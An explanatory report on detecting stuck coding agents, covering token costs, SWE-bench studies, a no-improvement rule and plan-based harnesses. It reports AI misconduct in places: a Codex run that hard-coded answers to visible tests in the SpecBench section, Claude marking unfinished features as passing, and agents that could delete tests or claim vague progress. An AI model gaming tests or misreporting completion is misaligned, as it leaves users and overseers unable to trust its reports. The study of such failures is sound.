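# Progress monitoring and subgoal budgets for long-running coding agents

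## What it means for a coding agent to be busy but not advancing

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out software tasks. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and tests, and continues until the task is complete or something ends the attempt. Examples include the commercial agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI) and the open-source agents SWE-agent and OpenHands. An attempt can last minutes or many hours, often with nobody watching. Progress monitoring means checking, while the agent works, whether it is getting closer to its goal. A subgoal budget limits how much time, money or activity the agent may use on one part of the task. People build both because an agent can keep taking new actions at a steady rate long after it has stopped making progress.

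### The loop and its bill

A language model only produces text. The程序 around it, called the harness, sends it prompts, carries out the actions it requests and determines when the attempt is over. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex. The harness sends the model instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a shell command to run. After a tool call, the harness executes the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when a reply contains no tool call.

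A turn is one model call and the tool action that follows it. Many papers call this a "step" or "round", and Bolin uses "turn" for the whole exchange from a user's request to the final message, which may include hundreds of tool calls. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first turn to the last. A trajectory is the full record of a run.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so every prompt has to repeat the conversation so far. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of a few characters, and they charge for the repeated text on every turn. Suppose the first prompt has *s* tokens and each turn adds another *a* tokens. Call *k* then sends *s* + (*k* − 1)*a* tokens, so turn 40 costs more than turn 4 even when the agent does the same thing in both. A run of *n* turns sends *ns* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total, and the second term grows with the square of the number of turns.

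Prompt caching and compaction make it cheaper to send the old conversation through the model again, but not free. With prompt caching, the provider stores its work on the unchanged beginning of the prompt and charges much less for reading it again. With compaction, the harness replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a shorter version. *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 3.7 million tokens per task on one benchmark, and that 98% of them were cache reads, meaning old conversation that the model processed again. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and finds that cache reads were also the largest expense in every phase of the work, although a newly generated token costs many times as much as a cached one.

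Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Effi*, call this growth the "token snowball". They object that the prompt grows at the same pace whether or not the agent has learned anything. They also suggest that stale material distracts the model, which then takes more turns and makes the prompt even longer. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

### How a finished patch gets its score

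Much of the research on agents that get stuck uses *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a set of 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects. Each problem pairs a real GitHub issue (a bug report or a request) with the code change that resolved it. Many of the problems turned out to be unfair because their descriptions were vague or their tests rejected correct solutions. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the problems, and OpenAI published 500 that passed.

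The agent gets the text of the issue and the code, and must edit the code to solve the issue. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests on the edited code. Tests in the first group failed before the original developers' fix and passed after it, so they show whether the edit solves the issue. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, so they show whether the edit broke something else. The edit must pass every test in both groups, and the agent sees none of them.

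SWE-bench Verified scores a run only after it ends, and the score is all or nothing: a patch that repairs five of six failing tests counts the same as an empty one. The score shows which runs failed, but not the turn at which a failed run stopped advancing. The agent's closing message is not conclusive evidence of progress either. Anthropic's guidance on evaluating agents distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. In its example, a travel agent program reports that it booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

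OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen its tasks in training, and recommends the newer SWE-bench Pro. The research institute Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Contamination matters less when comparing two harnesses that run the same model on the same tasks. But a model that has memorized a fix will probably get stuck less often than it would on unfamiliar code, so stagnation rates measured on the benchmark may be too low.

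### Dead, advancing, stagnating

An unfinished run can be dead, advancing, or stagnating. A dead run has crashed or is waiting for a reply that will never come. Its output stops, so a simple timer can detect it. An advancing run keeps producing turns and gets closer to done, if unevenly. A stagnating run produces turns at the same rate, and the agent still reads files, edits them, and runs tests, but no quantity that ought to improve is improving. Such a quantity is usually called a progress signal, and the obvious example is the number of failing tests.

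In a log of activity, advancing and stagnating runs look much alike. Sepidband and colleagues describe a Claude Code run on an issue in the automation tool Ansible that found the right file on its second model call and then spent 27 further calls on related tests and fixtures before it changed anything. The first edit came at call 29. Another 21 calls of testing and checking followed, and the run solved the issue at call 50, after 2.7 million tokens. An observer who counted edits would have given up on it at call 20. (With their own method, which makes the agent plan its change on a diagram of the function first, the same issue took 17 calls.)

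The clearest evidence that much of the extra activity in long runs is wasted comes from repeated attempts at the same task. Bai and colleagues had eight models attempt each of the 500 Verified tasks four times and ranked each model's four runs on a task by cost. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, the agents viewed and edited the same files again far more often. Task difficulty cannot explain this difference, because all four runs faced the same problem.

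Bai and colleagues also compared 100 tasks that all eight models failed with 230 that all eight solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens on the failed tasks, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. They think this is probably because models cannot reliably recognise an unsolvable task and stop. The totals fit that explanation but don't prove it, because a hard task would take more tokens even for an agent that quit at the right moment. Still, the spread between models suggests that some persist for much longer than others when they are making no progress.

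Fan and colleagues found a larger gap. SWE-agent with the small model GPT-4o-mini used an average of 8.8 million tokens on failed attempts and 1.8 million on successful ones. It solved only five of 50 tasks, so the lower figure rests on five runs, and the model was already old in 2025. Failed attempts could run so long because the limit on each was one dollar, and GPT-4o-mini was cheap enough for a dollar to buy a great many turns. Agentless, a system that takes its model through a fixed sequence of stages, used 58,000 tokens on failures and 54,000 on successes with the same model. It stops when its stages are done, whereas an open loop has no such end and lacks what Fan and colleagues call "futility detection".

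### Why the agent does not notice

Stagnation is hard for an agent to notice because each turn requires only a sensible next action given the latest output, not a judgment about whether the work is advancing. If a test fails with an error in a certain function, it is sensible to read that function, edit it, and run the test again. The agent can repeat this sequence without getting closer to a fix, even if each action is sensible on its own.

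The evidence that an agent is stuck is usually in its prompt, but scattered across dozens of earlier tool outputs. The basic agent loop doesn't count how often an error recurs or compare the current state with the state ten turns earlier. Compaction may make this worse, because a summary can easily keep the current hypothesis but omit that the agent has already tried it twice. The loop normally ends when the model sends a message instead of a tool call, so it continues as long as the model has another reasonable thing to try.

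A case from July 2026 shows how much a stuck agent can cost an ordinary user. *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, asked Codex to revive an ambitious project after a software glitch erased his chats in the Codex desktop app. The agent got stuck reviewing the same data over and over. It was running on a Mac Mini at home while he travelled in Europe with a poor connection, and he did not check on it. He had never set a limit, so his account bought five dollars of credit whenever the balance ran out, on some days more than 20 times. The bill came to just under $500, and OpenAI gave no refund.

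This is one man's account, without a published trajectory. Its only diagnosis, that the agent had taken its prompt "too literally", came from Codex itself and is weak evidence about the cause. The spending is clearer. The bill amounts to nearly a hundred automatic purchases of five dollars each. Each time, a program registered that the run had used up its credit and bought more. If the process had crashed on the first day, he would have lost almost nothing.

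### A constructed example: the parser run

Real trajectories run to hundreds of pages, so a small invented one is more useful for comparing methods. In this example, the parser run, an agent has to repair a program that reads configuration files. Six tests fail at the start, and the agent can run all of them, unlike an agent on SWE-bench Verified. It reads for seven turns, edits parser.py at turn 8, and runs the tests at turn 9. It then reads for two turns, edits, and runs the tests again, repeating this cycle until turn 41. All nine edits are different.

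The last column of the table gives the failure signature, which is the first error line of the test output with numbers, memory addresses and file paths removed so that repeats of the same failure match. For example, "ParseError: unexpected token at line 212" and the same message for line 340 have one signature. Signature A is that parse error, in which the parser rejects valid input. Signature B is a failed comparison, in which the parser accepts the input but returns the wrong value.

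**The parser run (constructed example; six tests fail at the start)**

| Edit to parser.py | Turn of the edit | Turn of the test run | Failing tests | Failure signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 6 | A |
| 2 | 12 | 13 | 4 | B |
| 3 | 16 | 17 | 5 | A |
| 4 | 20 | 21 | 4 | B |
| 5 | 24 | 25 | 6 | A |
| 6 | 28 | 29 | 4 | B |
| 7 | 32 | 33 | 5 | A |
| 8 | 36 | 37 | 4 | B |
| 9 | 40 | 41 | 5 | A |

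The number of failing tests reached four at turn 13 and never went lower, although each step looks like ordinary debugging. Edits 2, 4, 6 and 8 each lowered the number, and after each of the others the agent had a specific error to investigate. The agent alternates between making the parser more lenient, which replaces A with B, and making it stricter, which replaces B with A. The table doesn't show whether the real fault is in parser.py at all, or whether a tenth edit would have fixed it.

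If the first prompt holds 10,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000, the formula for the growing prompt gives a total of 286,000 tokens processed by turn 13 and 2,050,000 by turn 41. The model processed about 86% of the final total after the run had reached its best result at turn 13.

### What a harness has to decide

The designer of a harness has to decide what the harness should measure. If it counted only turns or tokens, the parser run would look healthy until it hit a limit, and at turn 41 the run is only about halfway to the 80-turn cap that Sepidband and colleagues set for their experiments. The number of failing tests is more informative, but many tasks come without tests that cover the goal. The signatures show the alternation, which is hard to see from the test count alone.

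An alarm at turn 17, when the count first got worse, would also go off in many runs that are about to recover, because repairs often break something temporarily. An alarm at turn 21 would have given the agent four attempts and left about 70% of the tokens unused. Waiting for more edits strengthens the evidence of stagnation but saves fewer tokens.

The harness also needs to respond to an alarm, by ending the run, telling the agent to change its approach, starting again with an empty conversation or passing the task to a person. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, argues that every run should end with a named result: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or exhausted. An error or an empty budget must never count as success. With these labels, whoever picks up the parser run learns that it stalled at four failing tests, without having to work that out from 41 turns of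 plausible activity.

Albergotti advises his readers to limit automatic top-ups. This settles all of these decisions at once, though crudely, by measuring only money and stopping the agent when its spending reaches the limit. The same limit would also have stopped an agent that was one edit away from finishing.

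## Signs that separate a stuck run from a slow one

A spending limit stops stuck runs and slow runs alike, so a harness needs some other sign to tell them apart while they are still going. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have looked for one in the records of finished runs, mostly on SWE-bench Verified, where the outcome of each run is known. Run length, the most obvious candidate, is a poor sign.

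### Long runs and hard tasks

In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) compared successful and failed runs of OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus. They counted every thought, action and result as a separate step. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands averaged 54 steps when it succeeded and 99 when it failed. SWE-agent averaged 152 and 180, and Prometheus 147 and 221. Across Verified and SWE-bench Lite, failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, and their lengths varied more.

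Successful and failed runs overlap too much in length for a simple step cap to work, despite the difference in these averages. SWE-agent's longest successful run on Verified had 447 steps and its longest failed run had 377, so a cap that spared every success would have stopped no failures. The runs date from October 2024 to August 2025 and used models that newer ones have since replaced, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. As *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out, each agent also ran on a different model, so the differences between agents may be due to the models.

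Hard tasks take longer and fail more often, so failed runs would be longer on average even if length had nothing to do with getting stuck. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) checked this with 9,374 runs from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The runs came from 19 agents, with models up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, that had attempted nearly all of the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when the paper compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that only some agents solved, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones.

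The second comparison is also flawed, because the agents that solve more tasks may simply work in more steps. Bai and colleagues avoided both problems by using repeated attempts, and found that the more expensive runs were hardly more accurate. So length is a weak predictor of whether a particular run will succeed, and Mehtiyev and Assunção advise against using it alone to detect failure. In one example, SWE-agent attempted the same one-line fix with two models. Claude 4 Sonnet solved it in 37 actions with a single edit to the source code, while GPT-4 failed in 36, after edits that produced 28 syntax errors.

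### Habits and repetition

How an agent uses its turns is more informative. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), while those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). They propose a monitor that flags early editing before the run has used much computing time.

I would expect such a monitor to recognise weak agents rather than stuck runs.

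Both correlations compare 19 agents, not good and bad runs by the same agent, and the same study found that these habits hardly change from task to task. Claude 3 Opus began editing at once on every task, while OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet waited until about the tenth step. An alarm for early editing would flag nearly every Claude 3 Opus run and almost no OpenHands runs, including those in which OpenHands got stuck. It would not flag the parser run either, because that agent reads for seven turns before it edits anything.

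Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, looked more closely at fewer runs. They took 40 runs each from RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands, which together contained 2,822 cycles of thought, action and result. They sorted the actions into eight types, such as searching, generating a fix and running tests, and looked for frequent sequences of four actions. They also labelled by hand how each thought, action and result related to what followed.

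Successful runs mixed fixes with reading, explanation and testing, whereas failed runs more often repeated one kind of action. In RepairAgent's failed runs, 11.3% of actions exactly repeated the previous one, compared with 5.3% in its successful runs. An action's result did not influence the next action in 6.5% of cases in failed runs and 0.9% in successful ones. OpenHands showed smaller differences in the same direction. In its failed runs, 1.3% of actions were repeats and 5.3% of results did not influence the next action, compared with 0.5% and 2.7% in its successful runs.

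The sample included only about ten successful runs per agent, and RepairAgent used GPT-3.5, which made elementary mistakes that current models probably make less often. Even in the failed OpenHands runs, barely one action in a hundred was an exact repeat, so most of the wasted work must take some other form. A detector that looks only for exact repeats would miss it, just as it would miss the nine edits in the parser run, which are all different.

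### Failed runs that look healthy

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models and a larger sample of 1,815 OpenHands runs on 47 Verified tasks, using eight models from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. For each task, it merged at least five successful runs into a branching map of known ways to solve the task. It then scored every run by how closely the run followed the map and how well it moved from exploring to editing to verifying.

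Of the 679 failed runs, 54.9% scored high enough to count as close to a known good process. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that roughly half of the failures are recoverable, since the agent followed a reasonable strategy and made a local mistake. They base this on the runs' resemblance to good ones rather than on attempts to rescue them, and the percentage depends on where they set the cutoff. Whether or not the runs are recoverable, the figure is discouraging for monitoring because it means that many failing runs look much like good ones.

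A run can look stuck and still succeed. Sahoo and colleagues call 122 of the 1,136 successful runs "Lucky", meaning that the agent reached a correct patch by a poor process. In 42 of these, the agent succeeded through repeated, badly organised attempts. A detector that stopped every run of this kind would have lost 42 solved tasks, nearly 4% of the successes.

Individual warning signs only weakly separated failed runs from successful ones. Cyclic patterns were 1.32 times as common in failed runs, and visits to files outside the known solutions were 1.58 times as common. The combined score did better, ranking a random successful run above a random failed one about 77% of the time. As a yes-or-no prediction, it was right for 72% of runs, but always predicting success would have been right for 63%. The score also requires several successful runs of the same task, which aren't available for a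 new task.

### The right code and the wrong patch

A harness might instead check where the agent is working. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,758 runs by three agents with seven models from the GPT-5 and Qwen3 families, which also predate the current generation. It compared the functions each agent read and edited with those the original developers had changed. With the five stronger models, 60% to 69% of the failed SWE-agent and OpenHands runs on Verified had nonetheless edited at least half of the right functions.

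Majgaonkar and colleagues had similarly found that 59% to 81% of failed runs edited every file that the developers' fix touched. On PolyBench Verified, which covers four programming languages, agents went wrong at an earlier stage. GPT-5 with SWE-agent edited the right functions in only 31% of its failed runs, and in 41% it opened the right files without reading the right functions. Some of the difference may come from models knowing the Python projects in SWE-bench Verified from their training.

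Kim and colleagues then sorted 914 failed SWE-agent runs in which the agent had edited the right functions. In 266 (29%), the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits survived in the final patch, a pattern they call "Confused Thrashing". In another 97 (11%), an edit came close to the developers' fix, but a later edit overwrote or damaged it. Five of these intermediate edits were identical to the developers' fix, and all five passed the full tests when Kim and colleagues resubmitted them.

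Thrashing was much more common in long runs than in short ones, while losing a nearly correct fix was equally common in both. Neither can be identified during a run, because both categories depend on the final patch, and the second also requires the correct answer. The study sorted only failures, so it doesn't show how often successful agents edit a file three times and discard the result. But the five lost fixes support saving a copy of the code whenever the test results reach a new best, which takes little effort. In the parser run, the copy saved at turn 13 would fail four tests, compared with five for the code at turn 41.

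### What each progress signal can show

These studies describe completed runs. A harness has to classify a run as stuck or slow before it ends, using only what it can measure at that point, and the usual signals differ in how well they separate the two.

**Candidate progress signals, with their readings in the parser run**

| Signal | What it can show | What it cannot show | Parser run |
|---|---|---|---|
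| Growth of the log | The process is alive | Whether the work is advancing | Grows every turn |
| Size of the code change | The agent has altered the code | Whether the alterations help | Nine different edits, no sizes recorded |
| Change of error message | The code fails in a new way | Whether the new failure is closer to a solution | Changes at every test run after the first |
| Number of failing tests | How much of the tested behaviour works | Untested behaviour, or progress inside a test that still fails | Reaches 4 at turn 13 and never goes lower |
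| Tests the agent cannot see | Whether the code works beyond the tests the agent used | Anything the hidden tests leave out | No such tests exist |

*ProgressWatch*, a component of the coding-agent supervisor Bernstein, relies on the first of these signals. It checks whether an agent's log file is still growing, reports a stall after 120 seconds without growth, and recommends killing the process after 300. The documentation describes a growing log as progress, yet ProgressWatch would never flag the parser run. It could also flag a healthy agent waiting for a ten-minute test suite if the log doesn't grow until the tests finish.

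The size of a code change is easy to measure but hard to interpret as a sign of progress, because a failed patch can be larger than the correct one. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib that doubled an image's resolution each time a program saved and reloaded it. The developers fixed it with three lines in one file. The best agent found that file and understood the doubling, but then tried to prevent it by editing four other files, and failed.

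A new error message can be real progress. If a missing import makes all the tests crash, repairing it may leave every test failing for a different reason, and only the message shows that anything has improved. But the message can also change because the agent is drifting away from the problem. On a polynomial-division bug in the algebra library SymPy, Majgaonkar and colleagues found that OpenHands and Prometheus met a series of increasingly unrelated errors and tried to patch each one. In the parser run the signature alternates between A and B, so a harness that compared only neighbouring test runs would count eight changes. One that remembered all earlier signatures would find nothing new after turn 13. (Repeated signatures can also serve as a predictor of failure, which a later section examines.)

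The number of failing tests measures progress more directly than any of these signs, provided that the harness counts against a fixed list of tests. Otherwise an agent could lower the number by deleting a test. Tests hidden from the agent are even better evidence, but ordinary work usually has none. On benchmarks, researchers can replay a run's commands afterwards and run the hidden tests on the code at each point.

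### A no-improvement rule

Because the number of failing tests goes up and down, a harness should compare it with the best result so far, not with the previous one. Let *f*₀ be the number of failing tests at the start and *f*ᵢ the number at test run *i*. The best result up to that point is

*b*ᵢ = min(*f*₀, *f*₁, …, *f*ᵢ).

A no-improvement rule raises an alarm when *b*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ₋ₖ, meaning that none of the last *k* test runs set a new best. The designer chooses *k*.

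The parser run first reaches its best value, 4, at the second test run, at turn 13. With *k* = 4, the harness raises the alarm at turn 29, because the test runs at turns 17, 21, 25 and 29 don't improve on that value. The agent equals its best result at turns 21 and 29, but a tie doesn't reset the count. The table gives the outcome for other values of *k*, with token totals from the formula in the previous section.

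**The no-improvement rule on the parser run**

| *k* | Turn of the alarm | Tokens processed by then | Saving compared with stopping at turn 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 162,000 | 92% |
| 2 | 21 | 630,000 | 69% |
| 3 | 25 | 850,000 | 59% |
| 4 | 29 | 1,102,000 | 46% |
| 5 | 33 | 1,386,000 | 32% |
| 6 | 37 | 1,702,000 | 17% |
| 7 | 41 | 2,050,000 | 0% |

With *k* = 1, the alarm goes off after the first edit, before the agent has made the only real progress of the run. From *k* = 2 onwards, each increase of one delays the alarm by four turns. Those four turns use more tokens as *k* rises, from 220,000 when going from 2 to 3 to 348,000 when going from 6 to 7.

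In return, a larger *k* avoids more false alarms on runs that would have recovered. Suppose that in a different invented run the project has 40 tests and the agent again gets from six failures to four by its second test run. It then splits the parser into two modules, which breaks code that used to work, and the next test runs show 19, 15, 11, 7, 2 and 0 failures. With *k* = 4, the alarm goes off at 7 failures, two test runs before the agent finishes. With *k* = 5, it never goes off, because the fifth of these test runs reaches a new best of 2. Raising *k* from 4 to 5 would also delay the alarm in the earlier parser run from turn 29 to turn 33.

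The monitor could also hold back the alarm while the count has fallen at each of the last two test runs. The refactoring then wouldn't trigger the alarm even with *k* = 4, but the parser run still would at turn 29, since its count never falls twice in a row. This wouldn't help if the refactoring left the project unable to start for five test runs, with all 40 tests failing each time.

A designer can choose *k* from records of earlier runs by finding the longest series of test runs without a new best in each successful run. The false-alarm rate for a given *k* is the share of successful runs in which this series was *k* or longer, because the rule would have flagged those runs. The records should come from the same agent and model. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), which covers 143,209 runs, reports that agents with nearly the same success rate can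 work in consistently different ways, so a value of *k* that suits one may not suit another.

The rule also works only if someone runs the tests. In the GPT-4 run with 28 syntax errors, the agent never ran the project's test suite, so a rule based on the agent's own test runs would never have triggered. The harness can avoid this by running the tests itself after every edit, or every few turns if the suite is slow.

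### When passing tests mislead

The rule assumes that fewer failing tests mean a better program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 30 tasks in which an agent builds a whole system from a written specification. The reference versions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel.

Each task has two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests, which check one feature at a time. It never sees the held-out tests, which combine the same features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a held-out test may require all of them in one query. The specification already demands these combinations, and a reference program for each task passes both sets. If *s*_val is the share of visible tests that a program passes and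 *s*_test the share of held-out tests, the gap is

Δ = *s*_val − *s*_test.

Zhao and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. An outer program called the agent repeatedly and chose which version of the code to develop further. Nearly all combinations achieved near-perfect visible scores, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's visible score was about 43 to 48 percentage points higher than its held-out score, whichever search method the outer program used.

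The gap between visible and held-out test results was largest on large systems. Its 90th percentile, the value that only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explains only part of the variation (*R*² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test but no held-out ones. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings they widened it.

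A rising score on visible tests can mislead a progress monitor, as one case on the C compiler task shows. Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same search, it produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search method, AIDE, kept the table because its visible score was higher. A no-improvement rule would have recorded a new best and reset its count.

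Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of "reward hacking", in which an agent satisfies the test instead of the user's intention. The term fits the lookup table better than it fits most of their cases, because they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together, as in a database that passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. An incomplete program written in good faith can fail this way too. The distinction hardly matters for a monitor, because in both cases no visible tests fail and the run appears to have succeeded.

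Adding visible tests for combinations of features narrowed the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it on the C compiler by 25 points. Tests that the agent writes itself are no more reliable. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) asked four agents using newer models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3) to build checks from written specifications. None produced faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. Some checks missed violations, and others required more than the specification did. A correct program would keep failing these overly strict checks, so a no-improvement rule would report a finished run as stuck.

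A harness can guard against some of this by hiding a few tests from the agent and running them whenever the number of visible tests passed reaches a new high. On the compiler task, the fall from 43% to zero would have exposed the lookup table immediately. Somebody has to write the hidden tests, though, and they stop being useful as a check once their results enter the agent's prompt, because the agent can then work on passing them as it does the visible ones.

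## Plans with items that can be checked off

The number of failing tests is only useful as a progress signal if the tests exist before the agent starts. When someone asks an agent to build a whole web application from a one-line description, there are no tests to count yet. The agent can instead first write a plan in which every item has its own test of completion. Each item is a subgoal, and the harness can measure progress by how many subgoals pass.

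### Two hundred features, all failing

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness that relies on such a plan. A large project doesn't fit into one context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, so the agent works in sessions, each starting with an empty conversation. Anthropic compares this to engineers working in shifts with no memory of the previous shift.

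Anthropic's engineers first ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop with little more than the prompt "build a clone of claude.ai", the company's chat website. The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context in the middle of a feature. In the next session, it spent much of its time guessing what had happened and getting the application to run again. Later in a project, the agent would start a new session, see that many things already worked, and declare the job done.

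Their solution gives the first session its own prompt, with instructions to write a progress file, a list of features and a script that starts the application, and to make a first git commit (a saved snapshot of the code). For the claude.ai clone, the feature list had more than 200 entries. Each entry describes a feature, lists the steps for testing it and has a field called "passes", which starts as false. One entry requires that the New Chat button create a new conversation. To test it, the agent clicks the button, checks that the welcome screen appears and looks for the new conversation in the sidebar.

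Every later session follows the same routine:

1. Read the progress file, the git history and the feature list.
2. Start the application and test its basic functions, so that any damage from the previous session comes to light first.
3. Choose the most important feature that still fails, and work only on that one.
4. Test the feature in a browser, as a user would.
5. Set "passes" to true, commit the code and add a summary to the progress file.

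The commits let the agent return to the last version that worked if a change goes wrong. In the parser run, the agent would not have made such a commit after any of the nine edits, because none completed a feature.

Anthropic added the browser test because Claude had been marking features as complete after running unit tests or sending a single request to the server, even when the features didn't work for a user. Anthropic says browser control improved the results dramatically, but the agent could not see the browser's built-in alert windows, and features that relied on them had more bugs. Anthropic presents the harness as a demonstration. It reports no success rates and no tests with individual parts removed, so it is unknown how much the feature list contributed on its own.

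### Agreeing on "done" before writing code

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* described a successor that divides the work among three agents. A planner expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification. A generator writes the code in stages called sprints, one feature at a time. An evaluator clicks through the running application in a browser to look for faults.

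Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree. During this negotiation, the evaluator also challenges excessive scope and weak tests, as Prabaker and Wilson (2026) explain in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk about this work at Anthropic. The generator writes code only after the two agree. The evaluator later grades the result on several criteria, each with a minimum score, and the sprint fails if any score is below its minimum.

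The main demonstration was a program for making retro video games. The planner turned a one-sentence request into 16 features spread over ten sprints, and the agreement for the third sprint listed 27 criteria for the level editor. Criteria this detailed made the evaluator's criticism specific enough for the generator to act on.

A single agent given the same request, without a planner or evaluator, produced an editor that looked plausible, but the characters in the game did not respond to the keyboard. In the harness's version, the player could move. This comparison is anecdotal because it covers only one run of each. Still, a checkable item such as "the arrow keys move the character" can catch this kind of fault, since it is either true or false.

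### Cursor's planners and workers

In January 2026, Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* described how Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, ran hundreds of agents for close to a week to build a web browser. The agents wrote over a million lines of code. Another project, which moved part of Cursor's own code from one web framework to another, took over three weeks and still needed careful review.

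Lin's first design gave all the agents equal status and one shared file of tasks. An agent had to lock the file to claim a task, and the agents held the locks for so long that twenty of them did the work of two or three. Replacing the locks revealed that no agent took responsibility for the difficult parts. They all made small, safe changes and worked for long periods without progress. The number of completed tasks could have kept rising during this time, so a list of items measures progress only if it includes the hard parts and an agent is responsible for them.

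Lin then separated the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers completed them, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, from February 2026, describes a later version without the judge. One planner owns the whole assignment and can give parts of it to subplanners. Each worker has its own copy of the code and ends its task by writing a handoff that covers what it did, its concerns, its findings and any departures from the instructions. The planner receives the handoff as a message and can change the remaining tasks.

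In the version that Cursor offers to customers, described in *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026), the agent proposes a plan and waits for the user's approval before it starts, because a slightly wrong assumption can lead to a completely wrong result after hours of unsupervised work. Cursor reports that these agents submitted much larger code changes than its other agents and that users accepted a similar share of them. This is the company's own comparison, and users may well give the two kinds of agent different tasks.

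### Magentic-One and the stall counter

Microsoft's Magentic-One, released in November 2024, already had an explicit plan and a counter for rounds without progress. It is a general assistant rather than a coding agent. An agent called the Orchestrator directs four others, which browse the web, read files, write code and run programs.

The Orchestrator works in two nested loops, as *Magentic-One* (2024) explains. The outer loop maintains the task ledger, which contains facts, guesses and a plan. The inner loop maintains the progress ledger. On every round, the Orchestrator fills it in by answering five questions, which together settle these points:

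- whether the task is complete
- whether the team is going in circles
- whether it is making progress
- which agent should act next
- what instruction that agent should receive

The Orchestrator adds one to a counter when the team is looping or has stopped making progress. If the counter is at two or below, the next agent continues the work. Once it passes two, the Orchestrator reflects on the failure and writes a new plan. This threshold gives the agents a chance to recover from small errors before the plan changes. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) also describes the system's reflection and replanning step.

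Suppose each round of the parser run consists of an edit and a test run, and the counter is at zero after the best result at turn 13. If the Orchestrator compared every result with the best so far, it would count stalled rounds at turns 17, 21 and 25 and then write a new plan. The no-improvement rule with *k* = 3 also raises its alarm at turn 25. But the Orchestrator is a language model making a judgment, and at turn 21 it could easily judge the drop from five failures to four and the change in the error to be progress.

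Some later systems rely less on the model's judgment. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that make value-added tax decisions, uses an ordinary program to maintain both ledgers. If a worker's output fails validation, is incomplete or arrives too late, the program retries that subtask up to a fixed limit. If the retries also fail, it marks the case as failed and keeps the record for analysis. The program can do this without calling a model because the subtasks and their order are known in advance, which is rarely true of debugging.

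*MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, gives each item in its ledger an identifier, a description, an owner and a status. Automated tools check that the entries are complete and consistent, partly to stop agents from using vague language to claim progress they haven't made. But if a tool confirms only that an item has an owner and a status, an agent can still mark unfinished work as "done".

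### What makes an item checkable

A checkable item needs a command that can test whether it is complete. A command can test "Loading this file produces an error that names the faulty line," but not "Improve error handling." Macedo ranks checks from most to least rigorous: a deterministic result such as a program's exit code, a fixed rule, delayed evidence from tests or real use, another model's judgment, and a person's approval. He classified 50 published designs for agent loops and found that 35 relied mainly on deterministic results or fixed rules and 11 on a model's judgment. These are written designs, so they show what people intended to check, not how well the checks worked.

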